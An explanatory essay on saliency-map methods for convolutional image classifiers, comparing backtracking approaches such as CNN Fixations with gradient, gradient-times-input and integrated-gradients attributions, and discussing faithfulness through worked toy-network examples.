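# Tracing a Convolutional Network's Decision Back to Pixels: Backtracking, Gradients and the Question of Faithfulness

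## What a saliency map claims about a network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "boat" or "pneumonia". For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional neural network, which computes the label through many layers of simple arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every step, but an explanation of the label would have to condense millions of multiplications into terms a person can follow.

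A saliency map is one attempt to explain a network's decision. It gives every pixel a number for its part in the decision and displays the numbers as an image, usually a heat map. The methods that produce these maps work on a trained network and do not train it further. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to designing a network so that people can read its structure from the start. They aim for a functional understanding, which characterises what the network does with an input and leaves aside its internal mechanism.

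### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one. The first layers are convolutional, and each holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, say 5 by 5. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and records the sum. It repeats this at every position. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Since the weights are the same at every position, a 5-by-5 filter on a greyscale image needs only 25 weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000.

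Each position in a feature map is one unit of the network, and the unit's output for a particular image is its activation. Before the sums go to the next layer, they pass through the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum of the pixels. Which units ReLU sets to zero varies from image to image.

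Many networks insert max-pooling layers between the convolutions. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small blocks, for example 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest activation in each. This shrinks the map and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in a pattern's position. Convolution and pooling also widen each unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. A unit in the first layer depends on a few pixels, while a unit several layers up may depend on most of the image.

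The last layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer before. The final layer has one unit per class. Its output is the class score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores $S_1, \ldots, S_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

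In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network typical of the period, with five convolutional layers (64 filters in the first, 256 in each of the others) and two fully connected layers, of 4,096 and 1,000 units. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For 17.7% of the validation images, the correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes, a respectable error rate for 2013.

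Saliency methods mostly explain a class's score rather than its probability, because the softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If a two-class network gives "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If the score for "dog" drops to -1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues encountered this problem when they generated images to typify a class. An optimiser can increase the class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, so they maximised the class score instead, and they explained that score in their saliency maps too.

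### A network small enough to compute by hand

Real networks are too large to follow on paper. A toy network with three input pixels, three hidden units and one class score is enough to show how the methods differ. It has no biases, no pooling and no softmax. The input is x = (2, 1, 1), and the hidden units compute:

| Unit | Formula | Sum for this input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 - x3) | 2 + 1 - 1 = 2 | 2 |
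| h2 | ReLU(-x1 + x2 + 2·x3) | -2 + 1 + 2 = 1 | 1 |
| h3 | ReLU(-x1 + x3) | -2 + 1 = -1 | 0 |

The class score is s = 2·h1 - h2 + h3 = 4 - 1 + 0 = 3.

This small network already has most of the features that make attribution difficult. The pixel x2 feeds h1, which supports the class, and h2, which counts against it. The unit h3 would support the class if it were active, but ReLU sets it to zero for this input. So it isn't obvious how much of the score of 3 to attribute to each pixel.

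### Three questions about a pixel

An attribution is a number assigned to an input pixel for its part in one class score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the network's input as $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ and its class scores as $S_1(x), \ldots, S_C(x)$. For a chosen class $c$, an attribution method returns one value for each component of the input, $R^c_1, \ldots, R^c_N$. A colour pixel has three attributions, which one can add together. Arranged in the shape of the image, the values form the saliency map, often with red for pixels that support the class and blue for pixels that count against it. One can compute a map for any class, such as "dog" on an image that the network labels "cat".

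This definition specifies the form of a saliency map but not exactly what the map measures, because "its part in the score" can be read in at least three ways. These readings can give different maps for the same image.

A saliency map can be read as showing sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues used this reading when they ranked pixels by the size of the score's derivative, which picks out the pixels that need the smallest change to affect the score most. A map can also be read as showing contribution, meaning how much of the network's actual score came from each pixel. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars, where sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution concerns "what makes this image a car?"

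Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. Suppose a person's capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar in x2 adds about ten times as much as an extra dollar in x1, so C is more sensitive to x2. But if the person invests $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, then x1 supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x2 only $10,000, so x1 contributes more. Both rankings are correct. An investor would use the sensitivities to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions to explain the total.

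*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. In the paper's example, Y = sin(X1) + cos(X2), the output at X1 = X2 = 0 is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine term. But the cosine is flat there, so the sensitivity to X2 is zero. The sensitivity to X1 is 1, even though the sine term contributes nothing to the output.

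Not all researchers agree that sensitivity should count as saliency. Simonyan and colleagues motivate their method with a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight seems a natural measure of its importance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, object that this example fails because a linear classifier's weights are the same for every image, so they can't show what is salient in a particular one. In a deep network the derivative varies with the image, which in their view reduces the problem without removing it. The objection seems right if one wants to know what each pixel contributed, but it has less force if one wants to know what to change in the image.

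Contribution has to be measured from a starting point. The $105,000 above assumes that the investor starts with nothing invested. If the investor starts with $100,000 already in x1, that investment contributes zero and x2 contributes the rest. For images, the starting point is a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black picture. Many methods then require completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) treats completeness as the mark of a true attribution method and puts plain gradients in a separate category. Ancona and colleagues use "attribution" more broadly and call sensitivities "local" attributions.

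The remaining reading is that the highlighted pixels are necessary, meaning that the network could not produce the score without them. The direct test is to remove pixels and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the classifier's output changed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes necessary features as those that change the prediction when altered, and distinguishes them from sufficient features, which support the prediction whatever the rest of the input looks like.

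Fong and Vedaldi turn each idea into a search. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own. The two regions can differ when the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a score equals the larger of two pixel values, as in max-pooling, and both pixels have the value 5. Deleting either one leaves the score at 5, so neither pixel is necessary by itself. The deletion game has to remove both pixels, while the preservation game can keep either one. A method that splits the score into contributions might well give each pixel half.

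Fong and Vedaldi found a similar mismatch in a real photograph of a truck. A method that passes values backwards through the network had highlighted the truck's rear bumper, but when they perturbed a box around the bumper, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Because this is a softmax probability, some of the rise may come from lower scores for other classes. Still, the network did not need the bumper to recognize the truck. Whether the map was wrong depends on what one takes it to show.

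Whether a pixel is necessary also depends on how it is "removed", because the network must still receive some value for it. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur, and argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on which variation of the input one uses.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but their terms are now common in work on images too.

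Suppose that a network labels a chest X-ray as diseased, and the saliency map covers a lesion in the left lung. A radiologist would find this persuasive, since the lesion is where a radiologist would look. But suppose that the network in fact gave its high score because of a marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images. Cover the lesion and the score barely moves; cover the marker and it collapses. The map is then plausible and unfaithful. A map with nothing but a bright spot in the corner would be faithful, and many people would take it for a malfunction. (Such markers are real: Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a network trained to tell hospitals apart had learned to detect a metal token in the corner of the X-rays.)

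A plausible but unfaithful map is arguably worse than no map, because it gives a radiologist reason to trust a network that will fail at another hospital. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation for it.

People can't test faithfulness by picking the maps that look right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in the test, since anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues warn that people are biased towards maps that match their expectations, possibly at the expense of maps that are more faithful to the network. They also note that when a map looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the method misdescribed a sensible network or correctly described a strange one.

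There is less agreement on what a map should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to its behaviour on a particular input. They add that formal measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The difference between behaviour and process matters when two networks give identical scores to every image but compute them differently. Both networks should get the same map if the standard is behaviour, but they may deserve different maps if it is the internal process.

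On either standard, faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method will go wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that single counterexamples have limited use because they refute only perfect faithfulness, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For saliency maps, researchers also have to specify which question the map is supposed to answer. A sensitivity map can show exactly how small changes to the pixels affect the output and still mislead a reader who thinks it shows how much each pixel contributed.

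For image networks, the methods go back largely to two papers from late 2013. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used gradients, while *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used backward projections and covered patches of the image. Researchers now also apply these methods to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *DAVE* (2026) uses several of the older gradient methods as baselines on such models, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how to apply Grad-CAM, a convolutional method, with patches in place of positions in a feature map.

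## Tracing the strongest activations back to the image

Backtracking is the most direct way to look for the pixels behind a class score. Once a network has processed an image, every unit's activation and the weights between units are available. Backtracking uses them to find the units in the last hidden layer that raised the score, then the units that raised those, and so on down to the image. It needs no gradients, and it traces contribution rather than sensitivity because it uses the amounts passed between units for that image.

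In *CNN Fixations* (2017), Mopuri, Garg and Babu worked out backtracking rules for the main network designs of the time. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2019. The "fixations" are the pixels where the traces end, loosely named after the points where human eyes rest.

### The rules for each kind of layer

The rules use the individual products in a unit's weighted sum. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ki}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $k$ in the layer above, then unit $i$ contributed $w_{ki}a_i$ to unit $k$ for this image. CNN Fixations ignores the bias, $b_k$.

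The trace starts at the final-layer unit for the class that the network predicted. In a fully connected layer, the method multiplies each lower unit's activation by its connecting weight and keeps every unit whose product is positive. Because ReLU leaves no negative activations, this happens exactly when the lower unit is active and the weight is positive. The method then repeats this step for each unit it has kept and collects the results in a single list. It sets no minimum contribution, so a unit that contributed 0.01 stays on the list along with one that contributed 10.

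The lowest fully connected layer takes its input from a stack of feature maps, so each unit that the method keeps there has a channel (the feature map it belongs to) and a location within it. From here down the selection is much stricter. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small window in every channel of the layer below. In the later layers of VGG-16, a popular network from 2014 with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, the window is 3 by 3 and there are 512 channels, which makes 4,608 products. CNN Fixations adds up the products within each channel and keeps only the channel with the largest sum:

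$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_p w_{d,p}\,a_{d,p}$$

where $d$ runs over the channels and $p$ over the positions in the window.

For example, a 2-by-2 window with two channels might have products (1, 0, 2, 0) in the first channel and (3, -2, 0, 0) in the second. The sums are 3 and 1, so the trace follows the first channel. Summing is reasonable if one regards each feature map as a detector for one pattern, since the -2 is then part of what that pattern contributed. But the trace misses the position of the largest single product, the 3 in the second channel, which gave the unit its strongest support.

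The method still needs a location in the winning channel, and the paper is inconsistent about how to choose it. In the text, Mopuri and colleagues keep the location fixed, so a unit at (10, 12) leads to (10, 12) in the layer below. They report that moving to the largest activation within the winning channel instead made no significant difference. But their printed algorithm for convolutional layers moves to the largest product, which in the example above is at the position with the product 2, and removes duplicates. If the location stays fixed, the trace goes to the position directly beneath the unit, even if the product there is zero.

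This difference affects how far the trace can move. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and each of its five max-pooling layers halves the width and height, so the last feature maps measure 7 by 7. If only pooling can move the trace, and each pooling step chooses one of four positions, a trace that starts in one cell of the 7-by-7 grid must end in the 32-by-32-pixel block under that cell, even though the unit's receptive field is many times larger. Under the printed algorithm, every 3-by-3 convolution can also shift the trace by one position in its layer, so the trace can reach any pixel in the receptive field. The two versions may well give similar heat maps after blurring, but they can trace the same activation to different pixels.

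In a max-pooling layer, the trace moves to the unit with the largest activation in the block. This is the only exact step, because the output is a copy of that unit's activation. Mopuri and colleagues justify the rule by noting that most networks use max-pooling. GoogLeNet and ResNet also have an average-pooling layer near the end, where every position contributes to the output, so following only the largest activation discards part of the evidence.

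ReLU needs no rule of its own, since an inactive unit has a product of zero and can't enter the list through a fully connected layer. At the image, the method merges the red, green and blue channels, so a pixel counts as a fixation if a trace ends at it in any channel.

### Networks with branches

Later designs contain parallel branches, so a trace can reach a point where several branches meet. GoogLeNet consists largely of Inception modules, which apply filters of different sizes in parallel branches and stack the resulting feature maps into one output. Each output channel comes from exactly one branch, so the method looks up that branch and continues there with the usual rules.

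ResNet is harder to trace. Each residual block adds its input, carried unchanged along a "skip" path, to the output of a few convolutional layers, so an activation after the addition has two sources. Mopuri and colleagues compare the two values at that location and follow the larger. If the skip path supplied 5 and the convolutional path 4, they follow the skip path and the explanation leaves out the 4. ResNet-101 has 33 such blocks, so every trace requires 33 of these choices. A trace that took the skip path most of the time would bypass most of the network's computation.

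The December 2018 version of the paper also covers DenseNet, in which each layer receives the stacked feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. Stacking keeps the channels separate, so each channel can again be traced to the layer that produced it. The code that Mopuri, Garg and Babu released includes demonstrations for AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-101, but not for DenseNet.

The method also applies to networks that write captions. In these networks, a convolutional part extracts features from the image, and a recurrent part then writes the caption word by word, reusing its earlier state at each step. The trace runs back through the recurrent steps, using rules like those for fully connected layers, until it reaches the image features. It then continues through the convolutional part as before.

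### From points to boxes and heat maps

The tracing produces a scatter of equally weighted points. Mopuri and colleagues turn these into a heat map by blurring them with a Gaussian, which makes the map brightest where many points lie close together.

To draw a box around an object, the method first removes outliers. It draws a circle around each fixation and discards the fixation if the circle contains less than 5% of all the fixations in the image. The radius is 9 to 11% of the image diagonal, depending on the network, which is roughly 29 to 35 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. If there are 1,000 fixations, the method keeps only those with at least 50 in their circle. It then fits the best box around the remaining fixations.

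Mopuri and colleagues write that the method has no hyper-parameters (settings that someone has to choose or tune) and uses no heuristics anywhere in the backtracking. The tracing does have nothing to tune, but the claim about heuristics is more doubtful. Keeping every positive unit in one kind of layer and a single channel in another is a choice, and one could equally have kept the best five channels.

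The claim also does not extend to the boxes. Mopuri and colleagues chose both outlier settings using a held-out set of images. For a separate test of how well the map covered an object pixel by pixel, they chose each method's threshold on the training images. This is normal practice, and they report it openly, but it means the localization scores measure the tracing and the tuned clean-up together. The clean-up also assumes that the evidence for an object lies close together. If a network relied on an isolated detail far from the rest of its evidence, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, the outlier rule could delete the fixations that reveal it.

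### The trace on the small network

In the three-pixel network, with the input x = (2, 1, 1) and the score s = 2·h1 - h2 + h3 = 3, the hidden units contribute 4, -1 and 0 to the score. Only h1 contributes a positive amount, so the trace drops h2 and h3. The unit h1 computes x1 + x2 - x3, and the pixels contribute 2, 1 and -1 to it, so the trace keeps x1 and x2 and drops x3.

This result is easy to compare with what the network does when a pixel is zero:

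| Pixel | In the trace? | Score with this pixel set to 0 (original score: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | -2 |
| x2 | yes | 2 |
| x3 | no | 6 |

The trace correctly finds the two pixels that raise the score, but it gives them the same mark, although the score falls by 5 without x1 and only by 1 without x2. It leaves x3 blank, which is right only in the sense that x3 doesn't support the class. x3 still influences the score because it lowers h1, which supports the class, and raises h2, which counts against it. The score doubles when x3 is zero.

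The pixel x1 also helps the class by contributing -2 to h2, the unit that counts against the class. The trace doesn't include this effect, but that makes no difference here because x1 is in the trace anyway. If a pixel helped the class only by suppressing contrary evidence, however, backtracking would never find it, because the trace does not enter units that lower the score. This could be a gap for classes that resemble each other, where the absence of a feature may decide the label.

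### "How you see me" and the Viterbi algorithm

Gandikota and Mishra (2018), in *How you see me*, describe a very similar procedure, though they do not cite CNN Fixations. They used only VGG19 (VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers), pretrained on ImageNet. Their method keeps one list of the important units in the layer above and fills a second with important units from the layer below. After tracing back through the fully connected layers, it can give a coarse location by dividing the image into a 7-by-7 grid and marking the box that corresponds to the top unit. It then continues through the convolutional and pooling layers to single pixels. In the convolutional layers, the trace moves to the strongest point in the chosen channel, as in the printed algorithm of CNN Fixations.

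Gandikota and Mishra name the Viterbi algorithm as their main motivation. In their textbook chapter *Hidden Markov Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain it with a diary that records how many ice creams someone ate each day. The task is to find the most probable sequence of hot and cold days given the diary. The second day can be hot after a hot first day, with a probability of 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.038, or after a cold one, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The forward algorithm adds the two values to get the total probability. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the larger value and stores a back-pointer to the state it came from. After the last day, it picks the most probable final state and follows the back-pointers to the first day.

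Viterbi finds the most probable path overall because each stored value already accounts for everything that came before. Gandikota and Mishra distinguish Viterbi from the forward algorithm by its back-pointers, but they don't mention that it also replaces the sum with a maximum, which makes the back-pointers meaningful. In a convolutional network, only max-pooling provides a true back-pointer, because it takes a maximum. A convolutional layer adds its inputs, as the forward algorithm does, so an activation usually doesn't come from a single unit.

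Backtracking through a network also differs from Viterbi in that it is greedy in the convolutional layers, making the best choice at each step without comparing whole paths. Suppose all weights are 1, and a unit receives 5 from channel A and 4 from channel B. Five pixels supplied 1 each to channel A, while a single pixel supplied all 4 to channel B. A greedy trace goes to channel A and ends at a pixel that supplied 1. A Viterbi-style search would compare the complete paths and end at the pixel that supplied 4. Backtracking therefore borrows only Viterbi's idea of walking backwards, without its guarantee of an optimal path.

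### A bias in every product

The algorithms that Gandikota and Mishra print contain one step that CNN Fixations lacks. In the forward pass, a unit's bias enters its sum once. Gandikota and Mishra add the bias to every product before they test whether the result is positive, and they give no reason for doing so. An input then passes the test if

$$w_{ki}a_i + b_k > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w_{ki}a_i > -b_k$$

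The bias now acts as a threshold. A positive bias lets through units with zero activation or a slightly negative contribution, while a negative bias excludes units with a small positive contribution. In a fully connected layer of VGG19, where a unit has 4,096 inputs or more, the procedure counts the bias thousands of times, so the adjusted products no longer add up to the unit's actual sum.

Suppose we add a bias of 0.5 to the class score in the small network. The contributions of 4, -1 and 0 become 4.5, -0.5 and 0.5, so the trace now keeps h3, a unit that was off for this input. Since h3 computes -x1 + x3, the trace continues to x3 and marks it as evidence for the class, although x3 is the only pixel that lowers the score. If instead h1 has a bias of -1, its pixel contributions of 2, 1 and -1 become 1, 0 and -2, and x2 disappears from the trace even though it contributes positively to h1.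 Neither change seems to have a sensible interpretation.

It is unclear how much this affected the published maps, because the text of *How you see me* does not match its algorithms. In the text, Gandikota and Mishra keep the "top n" contributors in fully connected layers and the single best channel in convolutional layers. A project page by Gandikota gives the same rules, with "top k" in place of "top n". Under these rules the bias makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every candidate (nine times the bias for each channel in a 3-by-3 convolution) and leaves their order unchanged. The printed algorithms instead keep every unit and channel above zero, so the bias matters. The text version also requires a choice of n, which the printed algorithms do not need.

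As with CNN Fixations, the final map depends on choices made after the tracing. Gandikota and Mishra place a Gaussian around each pixel and apply a threshold, and they chose the Gaussian's width and the threshold after trying several random values. They describe the method as suitable for networks up to VGG and leave ResNet and DenseNet to future work. The abstract of a later conference version of *How you see me* extends the claim to any neural network architecture, which is much broader than the VGG19 experiments can support. ResNet alone needs a rule that the 2018 method lacks, because each activation has two sources.

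### How much a path can explain

Even where backtracking works as intended, each path accounts for only part of the evidence. With 512 channels to choose from, the strongest may supply a small share of a unit's positive input, and the second strongest may supply almost as much, but the method records only the strongest. These shares multiply along the path, so if each choice accounted for half of the positive input at all 13 of VGG-16's convolutional layers, a complete path would account for about one part in 8,000 (2^13 = 8,192). The method starts with many units from the fully connected layers, so it follows many paths, which together cover more of the evidence. But a tiny change in an activation can still change which channel is strongest and redirect a path.

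Mopuri and colleagues are aware that they discard the size of the contributions, but they argue that the density of the fixations shows which regions matter more, because important regions receive repeated evidence. This seems only partly right. Ten weakly active units can start ten traces, while one strongly active unit starts one, so density measures how many units took part, not how much they contributed. The printed convolution algorithm also removes duplicates, so traces that merge at one unit count as one, which further weakens the link between density and importance. Excitation backprop, which *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes as top-down propagation through excitatory connections, starts from a similar idea but keeps graded values.

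A more basic problem is that the map may depend very little on the class, because the rule for fully connected layers is so generous. VGG-16 has three such layers, and the method keeps a unit in a lower layer if it supports any of the kept units above it. As a rough model, suppose that half of all weights are positive and that they are independent. With 20 kept units above, the chance that an active unit supports none of them is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After two or three layers, the list would contain nearly every active unit in the last feature maps, whichever class the trace started from. Trained weights are not independent, so the lists for different classes probably overlap less than this. GoogLeNet and ResNet have only one fully connected layer, so I expect the class to matter more there.

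An experiment in the 2017 paper supports the same conclusion. Mopuri and colleagues ran their method on a VGG-16 with random weights, and the fixations still fell on what they call meaningful locations. They present this as an advantage over gradient methods, explaining that backtracking can show where a network's activations are strongest even without class information. This is useful for studying architectures, but it is a warning sign for explaining decisions, because if the method highlights the object in an untrained network, a highlighted object in a trained network is weak evidence of what the network has learned. However, they show only sample images and do not measure how much the maps change when training replaces the random weights.

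Gandikota and Mishra similarly observed that their maps fell on the object even when the network had not been trained on its class. This is weaker evidence, since a network may well apply features learned from its training classes to an object from another class.

Some examples in *CNN Fixations* suggest that the maps do follow the predicted class. In photographs with several objects where VGG predicted an object other than the labelled one, such as a loafer or a macaque, the fixations fell on the predicted object. But the object that produces the strongest activations is also likely to determine the prediction, so a method that only found strong activations could pass this test too. Tracing two different classes in the same photograph would separate these explanations better. The maps also stay on the object when adversarial noise changes the prediction, which is hard to interpret for the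 same reason.

Mopuri and colleagues conclude that a single forward pass is enough for a "faithful" explanation, but they mostly measured whether the fixations coincide with objects. Nobody appears to have published a pixel-removal test of either backtracking method, or a randomization test beyond the sample images from the untrained VGG-16. There also seems to be no clear successor that traces individual units this way and repairs the losses at each step.

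## Gradients of the class score

Backtracking finds units that took part in a decision but discards how much each contributed, which gradient methods keep. The gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes. It takes little computation because training relies on almost the same calculation. A saliency map needs derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

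### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues start from the linear classifier $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, in which each pixel of the image $I$ has a fixed weight. A deep network has no such weights, but close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves much like a linear classifier. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

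so the derivative $w$ takes the place of the weights. In a network made of convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling, the approximation is exact within a small region around the image. As long as no unit switches on or off and no pooling block changes its largest activation, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. When a unit switches, the slope changes. A large network has a great many units, so even a small change to the image will probably switch some of them.

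Backpropagation computes $w$ in a single pass from the class score down to the pixels. It starts with the value 1 at the class score. A fully connected layer multiplies the values from above by its weights and sums the results at each lower unit, and a convolutional layer does the same with its filters flipped. ReLU passes a value on if the unit was active and otherwise replaces it with zero. Max-pooling sends each value to the position that held the largest activation.

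In the three-pixel network, with s = 2·h1 - h2 + h3, the backward pass assigns 2 to h1 and -1 to h2. The unit h3 was off, so it gets 0. The pixel x1 has a weight of 1 in h1 and -1 in h2, so its derivative is 2·1 + (-1)·(-1) = 3. The same calculation gives 2 - 1 = 1 for x2 and -2 - 2 = -4 for x3. The gradient is (3, 1, -4). Unlike the backtracking trace, it includes how x1 raises the class score by reducing h2, and it shows that a small increase in x3 would lower the score.

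A colour image has three derivatives per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each and keep the largest, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, -0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7. On the small network, which has one channel, the map would be (3, 1, 4). Because absolute values drop the sign, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Whether this loss matters depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is meaningful there. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They also cap the values at about the 99th percentile, because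 a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object. They used the top 5% as seeds for a separate colour-segmentation program and drew boxes around the result. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. So the gradient concentrates around objects to some extent, but this is evidence of plausibility, and the segmentation program contributed to the result.

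### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value turns a sensitivity into a contribution. For the small network this gives (3·2, 1·1, -4·1) = (6, 1, -4), whose entries add up to the score of 3.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Fall in score when the pixel is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | -4 | -4 | -3 |

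The two methods rank the pixels differently. Ranking by gradient size puts x3 first, because a small change to x3 would change the score the most. Ranking by gradient times input, which estimates how much each pixel's current value contributes to the score, puts x1 first, because x1 has a fairly large gradient and a larger value than x3.

The last column shows where the linear approximation fails. Gradient times input predicts that removing x1 will lower the score by 6, but the score falls by only 5, because the unit h3 switches on as x1 drops below 1 and adds as much as 1 back. When x3 drops below 0.5, h2 switches off, and lowering x3 further has no further effect on the score through h2. The gradient at the original input contains no information about either change.

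The contributions add up to exactly 3 because the small network has no biases. Within the region around the input, it computes 3·x1 + x2 - 4·x3, with no constant term. In a network with biases, the score also includes a constant, which gradient times input does not assign to any pixel.

As Smilkov and colleagues note, multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense in a linear system, where $w_i x_i$ is the natural contribution of $x_i$. It also tends to give sharper maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero always gets an attribution of zero, so if zero means black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks, including that of Simonyan and colleagues, take images with the average colour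 subtracted, and for them the pixels that always get zero are those of average colour.

### Saturation

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that the network plainly relied on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Yet x is the only input, and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

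The zero gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but it is wrong as a measure of contribution. Something similar could happen in an image network with a unit that detects stripes. Once an image has enough stripes to maximize the evidence for "zebra", adding or removing a few doesn't change that evidence, so the gradient for the stripes is zero even though they contributed to it.

Taking the gradient of the softmax probability instead of the class score makes saturation worse. In a two-class network, the slope of the probability P with respect to the difference between the two scores is P(1 - P). This slope is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at P = 0.999, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is most confident.

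### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, takes the gradient at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. For each pixel it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

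In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, nine lie below the kink at x = 1. If the gradient at the kink counts as zero, the result is 2·9/20 = 0.9. With 200 points it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%. Each step requires one gradient calculation.

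They recommend using completeness to check the error:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. It also means that attributions are in the same units as the output, so an attribution of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 units of the change in the output.

On the small network with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), integrated gradients gives (6, 1, -4), the same as gradient times input. Every point after the start of the straight line from black to the image is a dimmed copy of the image or the image itself. Because the network has no biases, dimming all the pixels by the same factor scales the sum in every hidden unit by that factor, so h1 and h2 stay on and h3 stays off. The gradient is therefore (3, 1, -4) at all these points, and so is its average. With biases, units can switch on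 or off as the image brightens, and the two methods then usually differ.

### The axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for their method mainly from axioms, because they doubt that experiments can separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. Two axioms come first:

- **Sensitivity(a)**: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this in the saturated example.
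- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.

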